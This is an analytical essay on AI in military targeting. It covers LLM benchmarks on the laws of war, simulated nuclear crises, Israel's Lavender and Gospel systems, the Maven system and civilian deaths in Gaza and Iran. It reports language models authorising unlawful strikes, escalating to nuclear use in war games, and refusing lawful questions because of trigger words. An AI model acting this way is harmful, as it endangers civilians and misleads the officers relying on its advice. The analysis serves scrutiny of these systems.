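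The grading also has a weakness, because the three language models that marked the answers (GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2) were among the nine being tested. They marked by majority vote, using checklists that three experts in military law had drawn up from the rules. The checklists limit the room for bias towards their own answers, but small differences near the top of the table deserve little weight.

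Across all the models, 38 per cent of violations involved disproportionate force, 27 per cent attacks on protected sites and 19 per cent indiscriminate attacks on civilians. The large commercial models mostly failed in borderline cases, for example by misjudging proportionality when they had to balance several military aims. The smallest models often authorised strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals have legal protection. Models generally complied with the constraints they identified, so Li and colleagues attribute most violations to models failing to identify that a rule applied. An officer can catch some of these failures by asking the model about the rule, but must notice the problem first.

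Small models matter because they can run on a laptop near the front when the enemy is jamming communications. Engineers often compress them further by storing their numbers less precisely, which saves memory. The compliance score of Llama 3.2-3B fell from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent under the heaviest compression that Li and colleagues tried, so an army that tested only the full model would have learned very little about the version on the laptop.

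The models' refusals to help plan attacks had little to do with the law. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as many scenarios as Claude Opus 4.6, yet complied with the law less often when it did answer. The three commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, although Li and colleagues judged the violence comparable. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test based on military law and doctrine, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B refused some questions about when troops may fire even though these had lawful answers, apparently because of words such as "engage" and "hostile intent". A soldier who refuses an unlawful order has to recognise what is wrong with it, but a filter that reacts to vocabulary could block a lawful request and pass an unlawful one in politer language.

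Older models did badly in a longer simulation. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) put three models through 14-turn simulated conflicts and counted strikes on purely civilian targets, which break the rule of distinction. Llama 3.1 ordered an average of 3.5 such strikes per simulation, GPT-4o 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 0.9. These averages are very uncertain, and only the difference between Llama and Gemini was clearly more than chance. The models are older than the leading ones in *WARBENCH*, but the two tests differ too much for a comparison of their scores to measure progress. Developers have released stronger models since early 2026, so none of these scores describes the best system an army could use now.

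### Models in simulated nuclear crises

The most widely reported experiment on language models and war came from King's College London in February 2026. It measured escalation, so it provides little evidence about whether software can tell a school from a barracks. It is relevant because armies also use language models to suggest courses of action, and a model that tends to recommend escalation could cause many deaths even if every target is correctly identified.

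In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, and their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

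In the paper, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 per cent. Much of the coverage said instead that AI had used nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts and demonstrations. Both sides engaged in such signalling in 95 per cent of games too, and King's College London's press statement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses that figure in its headline.

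Nuclear use looks more frequent when counted by game than when counted by decision. The models made about 31 choices per game between them. If each choice independently had a 10 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 96 per cent of games would include at least one (1 − 0.9³¹). This is only an illustration, because real choices in a crisis are not independent. According to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong that uses Payne's data, even the most aggressive model chose tactical strikes on military facilities, or anything more severe, in at most 11 per cent of its moves.

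The critique is aimed mainly at the game's accident rule. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace it with one up to three steps more severe. The models' moves reached all-out nuclear war three times. Two of these were accidents that replaced less extreme choices by GPT-5.2, and only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Payne says so in the paper, but he still counts the accidents against GPT-5.2 in his table of how far each model escalated.

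The scoring also rewarded escalation. Each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had chosen the more severe action, in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead won the game. The models may therefore have escalated simply to win. The rules may also help explain why no model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing, a result that Payne calls "somewhat alarming".

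One finding is less open to this objection because the scoring was the same throughout. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of those it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won 75 per cent. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, which may account for part of the change. Still, a model that passes a safety test without time pressure may behave very differently under the deadlines common in wartime targeting.

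Other critics doubt that such games reveal much about real crises. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that the games provide data on language models, not on human leaders. They also suspect that the models learned to escalate from their training text, since published nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept a defeat. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) objects that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch. Payne agrees that nobody proposes this, and is more concerned about models that advise on targets or assess escalation. Data on how models behave is what one needs to judge that use, though a game in which they command both sides is an odd way to study advice.

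*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) later tested models in a setting closer to giving advice. It asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to recommend one of five responses to a crisis, using real countries and giving no points for winning. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats of nuclear force were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. These results are much less dramatic than those from Payne's games, probably in large part because a single question doesn't put a model in a losing position or against an opponent who has just escalated.

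Neither study tested people in the same scenarios. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US-China war game in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but that game used older models and had no nuclear options.

Their most useful result for anyone considering such a model as an adviser is that the models' answers were often inconsistent. They put every question to each model five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. An officer who asked once would see a single recommendation and a short rationale, with no sign that the model might recommend something else on the next run.

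## What the record of AI-assisted targeting shows

Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran have each struck more than 10,000 targets in campaigns that used AI decision-support systems. These campaigns should provide the best evidence on whether the software saves civilians, but the militaries keep most of the relevant records secret. Outsiders have to rely on leaks, press briefings and death counts.

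### The Gospel and Lavender

Israel's two best-known systems are the Gospel, which looks for buildings and equipment, and Lavender, which looks for people. The Gospel searches surveillance data for likely military sites and recommends them to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said that it produced 100 targets a day in the Gaza war of May 2021, compared with 50 a year previously. By another estimate, it produced only about 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck in that war. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a think tank, found that the software had been trained on few examples of what not to target, because analysts had discarded the cases they judged not to be targets.

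Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with its sister site Local Call. It relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who described how the military attacked junior militants early in the war that began in October 2023.

1. Engineers gave the software data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it learned which features they had in common.
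2. It rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant.
3. Officers set a threshold, and everyone above it became a potential target. At the peak, this produced a list of 37,000 people.
4. An officer spent about 20 seconds checking that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks.
5. Other programs, including one called Where's Daddy?, tracked the man and sent an alert when he entered his family's home.
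6. Officers compared the number of civilians likely to die with the number allowed, and the air force bombed the house, usually with an unguided bomb.

According to the officers, the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after checking a random sample of several hundred names and finding that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. But affiliation can be a looser standard than the legal standard for targeting someone, and one source said that the training data had included civil defence workers. The figure also applies only to the threshold in force when the army took the sample. On days without enough targets, officers lowered the threshold, which added people the software had rated as less likely to be militants.

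The officers said they were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians along with one junior militant. One said that the limit dropped to five after the first week, which made it hard to attack a man whose whole family was home, and later rose again. In strikes on several senior commanders, the army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths. By comparison, General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the US-led war against Islamic State, said that the limit for a strike on a low-level commander in that war was typically zero.

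The Israeli military rejected much of this account. Its statement in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether a person is one. It said that analysts must verify each target independently and that commanders weigh the expected civilian harm from each strike.

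Part of the military's denial is hard to accept because, in a 2023 lecture, the head of an Israeli military AI centre described software that rated people by their similarity to known militants. He said officers ranked the results and chose a threshold, and that the system had helped to find Hamas missile commanders in 2021. Other parts of the denial could be true even if the officers' account is too, because the military was describing what its directives require and the officers what they did.

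The officers' accounts are not fully consistent either. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. If so, much of it happened before the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists. Another said the tracking programs did not cover everyone on the list until some weeks later.

Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that Israel used in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* finds more evidence of speed than of accuracy, but adds that nobody can fully check the claims about Lavender without access to the army's systems.

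### Errors and permitted deaths

The rules on how many civilians a strike could kill probably mattered more than Lavender's 10 per cent error rate, shocking as that rate is. Suppose an army bombs 100 marked men at home, and each bomb also kills ten relatives or neighbours. If 90 of the men are militants, those strikes kill 900 civilians. The other ten men are civilians themselves, so those strikes kill 110. A perfect classifier would prevent those 110 deaths out of 1,010, or about 11 per cent. Keeping the flawed classifier but halving the bystander deaths per strike to five would prevent 500.

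The average number of civilians killed per strike was probably well below the highest number allowed. Gaza's health ministry counted about 15,000 deaths in the first six weeks. Even if all those people had died in strikes that each killed one marked man and 15 civilians, there would have been fewer than 940 such strikes, yet one officer spoke of hitting thousands of people this way. By the same arithmetic, the army cannot have bombed all 37,000 people on the list and killed 15 civilians each time.

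The UN's humanitarian office has reported at least 64,656 Palestinians killed since October 2023, including more than 18,000 children, according to the Lieber Institute. That total does not separate fighters from civilians. Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths in air wars, documented more than 6,000 civilians likely killed in the first month. Neither count shows which deaths followed from a software recommendation.

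### Maven and the language model inside it

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System. Palantir built it for a Pentagon project that began in 2017 with software for recognising objects in images and video. By 2024, the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, combined data from 179 sources. The software puts yellow boxes around possible targets and blue boxes around friendly forces and no-strike zones.

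Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* quotes a Pentagon demonstration in which the user turns a detection into a proposed target with three mouse clicks. The software then helps choose the best available weapon, and the user can move straight to arranging the attack. The same work used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving information between them by hand.

The Decoder reports that the system factors stocks and each weapon's past performance on similar targets into the choice of weapon, and that it also evaluates the legal grounds for a strike. The legal evaluation is worrying because even the best language model in the experiments broke about one legal constraint in twelve. An officer who sees a favourable legal assessment may not check for rules the software missed.

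During the Iran war, Maven included Anthropic's model Claude. The Washington Post reported that the system had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Defense One (2026) objects to accounts that put Claude at the centre of the military's decisions, because Claude is one part of Maven. The editorial's warning about frontier models therefore applies to only part of Maven.

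The older object-recognition software also makes mistakes. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time. The share of mistaken strikes could be far lower than 40 per cent, because analysts can reject wrong identifications before they cause harm. But with an error rate that high, analysts have to check the software's identifications carefully.

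US Central Command has said that AI tools help its staff work faster and that people make the final decisions about what to strike. The Israeli military also says that people decide. Both statements would be true whether an officer spent an hour or 20 seconds on each target.

The pace of the campaign doesn't show how long people spent checking each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but fifty teams working at the same time would have 72 minutes for each. Planners can also approve targets weeks before a war starts. Calculating the time spent on checks would require records of when each officer opened and approved each target.

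### The pace of the strikes on Iran

The US military struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign in Iran with help from the Maven Smart System, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in The News International as *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

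Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) conservatively estimates that the United States and Israel together hit 4,000 targets in the first 100 hours of the Iran campaign. The US-led coalition against Islamic State took more than six months to hit that many. Israel averaged about 478 targets a day at the start of the Gaza war, although it hit 1,600 in Lebanon on one day in September 2024.

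It is less clear how much of the speed came from software. The US military described the first day's firepower in Iran as roughly double that of the first day of the 2003 Iraq war. Firepower is different from the number of targets, but the comparison shows that an air force without Maven could already mount an attack half the size. Smaller, more accurate weapons and months of planning may therefore explain part of a tenfold increase in targets.

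The pace also fell as the war went on. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in a briefing reported by Sandboxx that US forces had struck more than 5,000 targets after ten days. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* describes a sustainable rate of 300 to 500 a day. The Independent's *US-Iran war in numbers* (2026) puts the average at 273 a day in the two weeks before the April ceasefire. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets over all 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

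Software could have kept suggesting targets at the original rate. Some reports put Maven's capacity, with language models added, at 5,000 targets a day. US forces struck far fewer in Iran, so something else probably limited the strikes, such as the supply of aircraft and munitions or a shortage of targets that commanders thought worth attacking.

Gaza provides better evidence that AI raised the number of strikes. +972 Magazine reported that before October 2023, the Israeli air force ran out of targets of military value when it attacked 100 to 200 a day. Airwars cites this in explaining how the Gospel allowed Israel to keep up a much higher rate for longer. The army could still have bombed heavily without the Gospel, for instance by hitting the same places twice, so the size of the increase is unknown.

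### Civilian deaths per target

Estimates of the civilian toll in Iran differ by more than a factor of two. *Between Missiles and Repression*, by HRANA, the news agency of Human Rights Activists in Iran (HRA), documents at least 1,701 civilians killed between 28 February and 8 April 2026, and lists another 714 dead whose status the group could not confirm. *At least 7,650 killed in 40 days of war, including 1,030 civilians* (2026), by the human rights organisation Hengaw, reports far more deaths overall but fewer civilian deaths.

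The highest count of civilian deaths is the Iranian health ministry's 2,362. NIAC's *Civilian Casualties and Housing Damage in Iran* lists it alongside the other two. According to Iran Human Rights, a different Iranian state body counted 3,468 deaths and said 45 per cent were civilians. That would be about 1,560 civilians, about 800 fewer than the ministry counted.

Responsible Statecraft's *The US kill count in Iran makes the phrase ‘precision strikes’ absurd* (2026) still used HRANA's April figure in late September because there was no official total, but the figure was out of date by then. AlaaElDin and Singh (2026), in *Iran war escalation raises concern over civilian death toll*, report that US strikes killed 18 people on a single night at the start of September, according to Iran's health minister. The Iranian Red Crescent said four of them were at a wedding.

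Dividing the 1,701 civilian deaths reported by HRANA by the 13,000 targets gives 0.13, or about one civilian death for every eight targets. This ratio proves neither precision nor carelessness.

The death count includes people killed in both American and Israeli attacks, but the target count includes only targets that US forces struck. Airwars estimates that Israel hit about as many targets as the United States in the first four days. If that continued, the true number of civilian deaths per target would be half as large. Allowing for this, the lowest and highest civilian counts give a range of 0.04 to 0.18 deaths per target. The White House count also covers 38 days, while HRANA's covers 40. The number of deaths per strike may be lower than the number per target, since an air force may strike one target several times and drop several bombs each time.

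The ratio also changed greatly during the war. HRA had counted more than 1,100 civilian deaths by 4 March and, according to Airwars' *Civilian Harm in Iran after One Month of War* (2026), at least 1,443 by 23 March. The table compares these counts with the number of US targets. The target numbers in the second and third rows are estimates based on the average of 273 a day in the last two weeks.

| Period in 2026 | US targets struck | Civilian deaths added to HRA's count | Deaths per US target |
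|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February to 4 March | 2,000 | 1,100 | 0.55 |
| 5 to 23 March | about 7,200 | 343 | 0.05 |
| 24 March to early April | about 3,800 | 258 | 0.07 |

US forces used Maven from the first day, so using it cannot explain a tenfold fall. The first day included the strike on a school in Minab, which alone killed more than 150 people. By the end, 3.2 million Iranians had left their homes, according to NIAC, and many were presumably no longer near the targets. US forces had also switched to cheaper, shorter-range munitions. The Iranian government's internet blackout made later deaths harder to document, so part of the fall may not be real.

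Earlier campaigns do not provide a baseline. Airwars' minimum figures work out to about 0.17 civilian deaths per target on the first day of Israel's 2024 escalation in Lebanon, 0.22 in its 12-day war with Iran in 2025, and 0.26 in the US campaign in Yemen that year. Yemen had the highest ratio even though US forces hit fewer than 20 targets a day there. None of these campaigns is known to have been fought without AI. Israel had used the Gospel since 2021, and the Pentagon has credited Maven with supporting strikes in Yemen in 2024.

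### Causes that have little to do with software

Airwars lists population density, rules of engagement, the type of target and the quality of intelligence among the factors that determine how many civilians die. An accurate strike in a crowded city can therefore kill more people than an inaccurate one in the desert. US targets in Iran were concentrated in the most populated areas, and Tehran province accounted for about 45 per cent of the incidents HRANA documented.

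The choice of munitions also affects civilian harm, because better software for finding militants does not protect their neighbours if the army then uses a bomb that brings down the building. US intelligence estimated in 2023 that about 45 per cent of the munitions Israel's air force had used in Gaza were unguided. The Israeli military says that a clear majority of its munitions are precision-guided, and that aircraft systems calculate where to release the others. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said the army kept its expensive precision bombs for important people.

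The Pentagon also moved in 2025 to cut the offices that helped commanders avoid civilian harm. If civilian deaths per strike rose in 2026, those cuts could be part of the reason. They could also worsen any harm from AI, because fewer people would be left to question the software's suggestions.

HRANA lists the use of AI with minimal human oversight among its concerns about the Iran war, along with poor target verification, inadequate warnings and large explosive weapons in populated areas. Its evidence is much stronger on the physical effects of strikes than on the role of AI. Witnesses and photographs can establish where a bomb fell and sometimes what kind it was, but they cannot show what an officer saw on a screen beforehand. The journalist Azmat Khan, who investigated earlier American air wars, told Responsible Statecraft that the same problems, above all the misidentification of civilians,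 appeared again in Iran. Her account is some evidence that AI had not solved the problem, but it does not show whether such mistakes had become more or less common.

Even perfect records might not allow anyone to divide the deaths neatly between AI and loose rules, because the two multiply each other. Suppose analysts can find 100 targets a month without software and 1,000 with it. Suppose also that strict rules lead to one civilian death per strike and loose rules to ten. If the army strikes every target, the monthly deaths would be:

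| | Strict rules | Loose rules |
|---|---|---|
| Without software | 100 | 1,000 |
| With software | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Introducing the software adds 900 deaths under strict rules and 9,000 under loose ones. The 10,000 deaths under loose rules with the software can't meaningfully be divided into a share caused by each, because removing the software alone would prevent 9,000 of them, and so would tightening the rules alone.

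In the officers' account of Lavender, the army first decided that every member of Hamas's military wing could be a target at home, whatever his rank. It then turned to software because people could not research tens of thousands of names. The decision created much of the software's work, and the army could not have carried it out in the same way without the software.

### Lack of evidence and evidence of harm

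OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports the Israeli military's claim that the Gospel reduces civilian casualties, and critics' view that the system is unproven at best. Neither Israel nor the United States has published a comparison of strikes with and without AI that would support the claim. So for the main systems in use, the editorial is correct that there is no evidence of fewer deaths.

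The lack of evidence that AI reduces deaths does not mean that it doesn't. Targeting software is like a drug that nobody has tested. It could be preventing many deaths, but casualty counts don't include the people who would have died in a strike that an officer cancelled after a warning.

The fact that armies have not published figures showing a large reduction in civilian deaths is weak evidence against such a benefit. A military accused of reckless bombing would have good reason to publish figures showing that its software had halved civilian deaths. It would also have reasons to keep them secret, such as hiding its methods from the enemy or avoiding questions about the remaining deaths.

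The war in Gaza refutes the claim that armies with advanced targeting software will necessarily kill few civilians. It doesn't show that fewer people would have died without the software. One officer told +972 Magazine that he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Without Lavender, an equally angry army might have bombed fewer homes because it had fewer names, or it might have shelled whole districts. The officers' accounts make fewer bombings the more plausible outcome for the attacks on junior militants, because they say the supply of names allowed those attacks to continue.

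### The records that would settle the question

A proper test would start with a record of every strike, including its time and place, the target, the weapon, the rules in force and the civilian deaths that planners expected. The record would also need to include which software the planners used, what it recommended, how long a person spent reviewing the recommendation and what that person changed. It should cover strikes that officers rejected or called off, because much of the benefit would appear there.

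Someone outside the army would then have to count the dead at each site, because an army that has mistaken a family for fighters will record the family as fighters. Its own data will show a successful strike with no civilian harm, and will look better as these identification errors become more serious.

Finding comparable strikes without AI would be the hardest part. If officers use the software mainly in crowded cities and plan attacks on remote bases by hand, AI-assisted strikes will look deadlier even if the software helps. If they use it mainly for easy targets, the software will look safer than it is. An army could reduce this problem by giving the tool to some units before others, in random order, while keeping the rules and weapons the same. Few armies can equip every unit at once, so this need not deprive anyone of protection they would otherwise have had.

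If 5 per cent of strikes harmed civilians without the tool and 4 per cent did with it, the test would need about 6,700 strikes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. That is roughly as many as all the US targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war. If the tool halved the rate to 2.5 per cent, about 900 strikes in each group would be enough. Researchers would also have to compare how many strikes each group carried out.

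Some of this information already exists. HRANA has documented 6,324 incidents in Iran, checking the time, place and nature of each against at least two independent sources. The Pentagon could match these incidents with its own strike records. Its officials said they could not determine whether AI had played a part in some strikes in 2024. But Maven now handles each target from detection to attack in a single system, which should make it much easier to log what the software suggested and who approved it.

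## What individual incidents show

Investigators can sometimes find where a mistake began by examining a single strike, which they can't do from a casualty total. The best-documented case is the American missile attack on a school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, on the first day of the war.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and the pharmacy beside it. Airwars (2026) recorded at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Other counts range from about 150 to 175 deaths.

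The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, across from a naval base. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that traced how the site had changed. By 2017 the school seems to have had its own walls and entrances, and a 2018 satellite picture showed a football pitch and playground markings. US databases continued to list the compound as military. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. Few people may have looked again, because the Defense Intelligence Agency had historically not made Iran's navy a top priority, according to The New York Times (2026).

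Reports differ on AI's part in the attack. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Both accounts could be true, because if a database lists a school as part of a naval base, software that uses it may well recommend the school as a target, and so might a person reading the same entry. Nobody has published a finding on whether Claude, the language model inside Maven, had any part in choosing this site.

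Maven also cut the time planners needed to finish target lists from hours to minutes. Some people at US Central Command reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it flagged nothing for Minab. This is an error of omission, which the aircraft-recognition test at West Point did not cover.

CNN's sources gave a different account. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), they said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about outdated intelligence, and that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to check it again. The two accounts might concern different software or different warnings, but they point to different remedies. Engineers can add a warning if the software lacked one, but if officials ignored a warning, improving it will do little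 good unless somebody has the authority to hold up the strike.

Bloomberg reported that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the attack.

More AI might have saved the school, because software can compare old and new satellite images, and such a comparison would probably have exposed the mistake. An alert of this type is among the four that Lewis and Ilachinski proposed in 2022. Military experts who spoke to Semafor said it was unclear whether anyone had requested a comparison. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", but after the strike it added a feature to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target.

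A preliminary inquiry had concluded by 11 March that the United States was at fault for the school strike, and The Washington Post (2026) confirmed through its own sources that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. In July members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release its findings, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. By October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The report was still unpublished on 26 November, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.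 Erfan's headline goes too far, because Bloomberg relied on officials describing an unreleased review, and they listed overreliance on AI alongside old intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts.

The only public official findings come from the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, which reported in September. It concluded that the United States had aimed at the school building itself, and rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had gone astray. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's finding of "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. That crime is different from deliberately attacking civilians. The mission's conclusion is also compatible with stale data, since the planners could have targeted the building without knowing it was a school.

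The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but it remains unclear how much the software influenced that decision, since the person may have had only a few minutes and an old file to work from.

### A student in Iraq and three labourers in Syria

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone had killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car in western Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away.

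That month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. In their joint investigation, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), Airwars and The Independent asked the military whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson first answered that an internal investigation had found no indication of AI at any point in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 Moore had described.

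The first answer is less reassuring than it seems, because investigators would find no indication of AI if they never checked for it. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm, and none of them covered the technology used to choose the target.

If Maven did help, it could plausibly have made a false detection, because its accuracy can fall below 30 per cent in deserts like western Iraq's, where weather abruptly changes the landscape. But the car may also have been a genuine target and al-Rawi a bystander. In that case, even perfect recognition of the car would not have protected him, because he needed someone to notice him before the missile arrived.

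In January 2025, the US Air Force's chief of staff signed a letter of condolence to the family that did not mention the circumstances of the strike. The family says it received no compensation from the US military. Sources disagree on some basic facts. The Pentagon admitted one civilian casualty from that night's strikes, according to the joint investigation, while the incident record in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* describes an admission of two deaths that might have occurred in either Iraq or Syria. Most sources say that al-Rawi belonged to no armed group, but one listed him among a militia's dead.

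An older case shows more clearly what the software did. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Three farm labourers were driving home about 300 metres away. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected their vehicle after human observers had missed it, and that the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two of the men. The third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

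Maven correctly detected a vehicle, which people then treated as a threat. Nobody else had seen it, so the three men might well have got home if the software had missed it too. Few other incidents allow such a direct guess at what would have happened without AI. This one also gives reason to doubt that better detection will protect civilians, since an extra detection helps them only if whoever receives it can tell that they are civilians.

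### The strike on Ibrahim Biari

The software seems to have worked in the attack on Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander in northern Gaza. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Israeli intelligence could not find Biari, who it believed was hiding in tunnels, until engineers added AI to an existing audio tool. The tool analysed his phone calls and gave an approximate location. On 31 October 2023, Israel bombed that part of the Jabalia refugee camp. The attack killed Biari and, by Airwars' count, more than 125 civilians.

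People decided that Biari was worth attacking and chose the bombs. An approximate location may have made the attack deadlier, because an air force that doesn't know exactly where its target is has to bomb a wider area. The Israeli military said that Biari had helped direct the attack of 7 October 2023, and that collapsing tunnels had brought down the buildings above them. Hamas denied that any of its commanders was there. The UN human rights office said at the time that the attack might be disproportionate and could amount to a war crime.

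Much of the legal question depends on how many deaths the planners expected, and Israel has not made that estimate public. If they expected a dozen and the tunnels caused the other deaths, their model of the ground was badly wrong. If they expected more than 100, they judged that killing one commander justified killing that many civilians. Officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said that the army did accept death tolls that high for several senior commanders, which makes the second explanation believable. A more accurate audio tool would not have corrected either failure, though a precise location might have allowed the army to use a smaller bomb.

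### Zaporizhzhia and Bakhmut

The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 was searching for fuel canisters. It apparently exploded near the civilians because of a navigation error, so the software may not have mistaken a person for a canister.

The weapon used in Zaporizhzhia was new in that it could travel to a city and search it. News reports described the deaths there as the first civilian deaths from an autonomous weapon. That is true only if the term excludes landmines, which have killed civilians for generations.

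People had made the important decisions before the drone arrived. They chose a city, a type of target that civilians also use, and a weapon that nobody could call back. An operator watching through the drone's camera might have seen three people running and steered away. But Russian operators have killed many Ukrainian civilians with drones they steered themselves, so we can't assume that a human pilot would have saved these three.

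The earlier Ukrainian test near Bakhmut, in which ten drones killed at least two combatants, went as planned as far as anyone has reported. It shows that such a weapon can find soldiers at the front, where there are few civilians to mistake for them, but it gives very little evidence of how often the weapon would be wrong. Even if all ten drones chose correctly, the system could still have an error rate of 26 per cent, since a system with that rate would make ten correct choices in a row about once in 20 tests (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

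### A Chinese ship's cargo

AI can also contribute to an attack without picking a target. In 2026, a US intelligence report partly written by AI reportedly gave a false description of a Chinese ship's cargo, and officials stopped an operation before the mistake did any damage. A resulting clash with China could have killed far more people than any of the strikes above.

The human check worked in this case. It probably had a better chance than the check in Minab, because an operation against a Chinese ship is rare and gets senior people's attention, while the school was one of about 1,000 targets in a day. Errors are also harder to spot in fluent text than in a box drawn around a truck. Airwars reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Maven's image recognition, now uses AI so routinely that it has created a standard label for intelligence products made with it.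 Readers can use the label to see which reports to check, but it will be less useful once most reports carry it.

### What a ban on AI recommendations would have prevented

Suppose that armies had obeyed a ban on using AI to recommend targets, and that everything else had stayed the same.

| Incident | What AI did | What went wrong | Would the ban have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab | Reportedly recommended the site | Intelligence was years out of date | Possibly, by slowing the campaign |
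| Al-Rawi | May have helped to find the target | Unknown | Unknown |
| Barisha | Detected a vehicle | People took labourers for a threat | Probably, if the ban covered detection |
| Biari | Estimated a known commander's location | Planners accepted or failed to foresee a huge toll | Only if the ban covered locating people |
| Zaporizhzhia | Flew and attacked without an operator | Apparent navigation error | No |
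| Chinese ship | Wrote part of a report | The cargo was misdescribed | No, but people stopped the operation |

Minab is the hardest incident to judge. A ban would not have corrected the database, and an analyst working by hand could have copied the same false entry. But Maven reportedly allowed about ten times as many strikes in a day as before. If planners had picked a tenth as many targets at random from the list, each site would have had roughly a one in ten chance of being hit on the first day. Their choices would not have been random, but a minor naval site was not an obvious first choice. Hitting the site later could by itself have saved most of the children, because families tend to keep them home from school once bombing starts. Slower work might also have given somebody time to look at a recent photograph.

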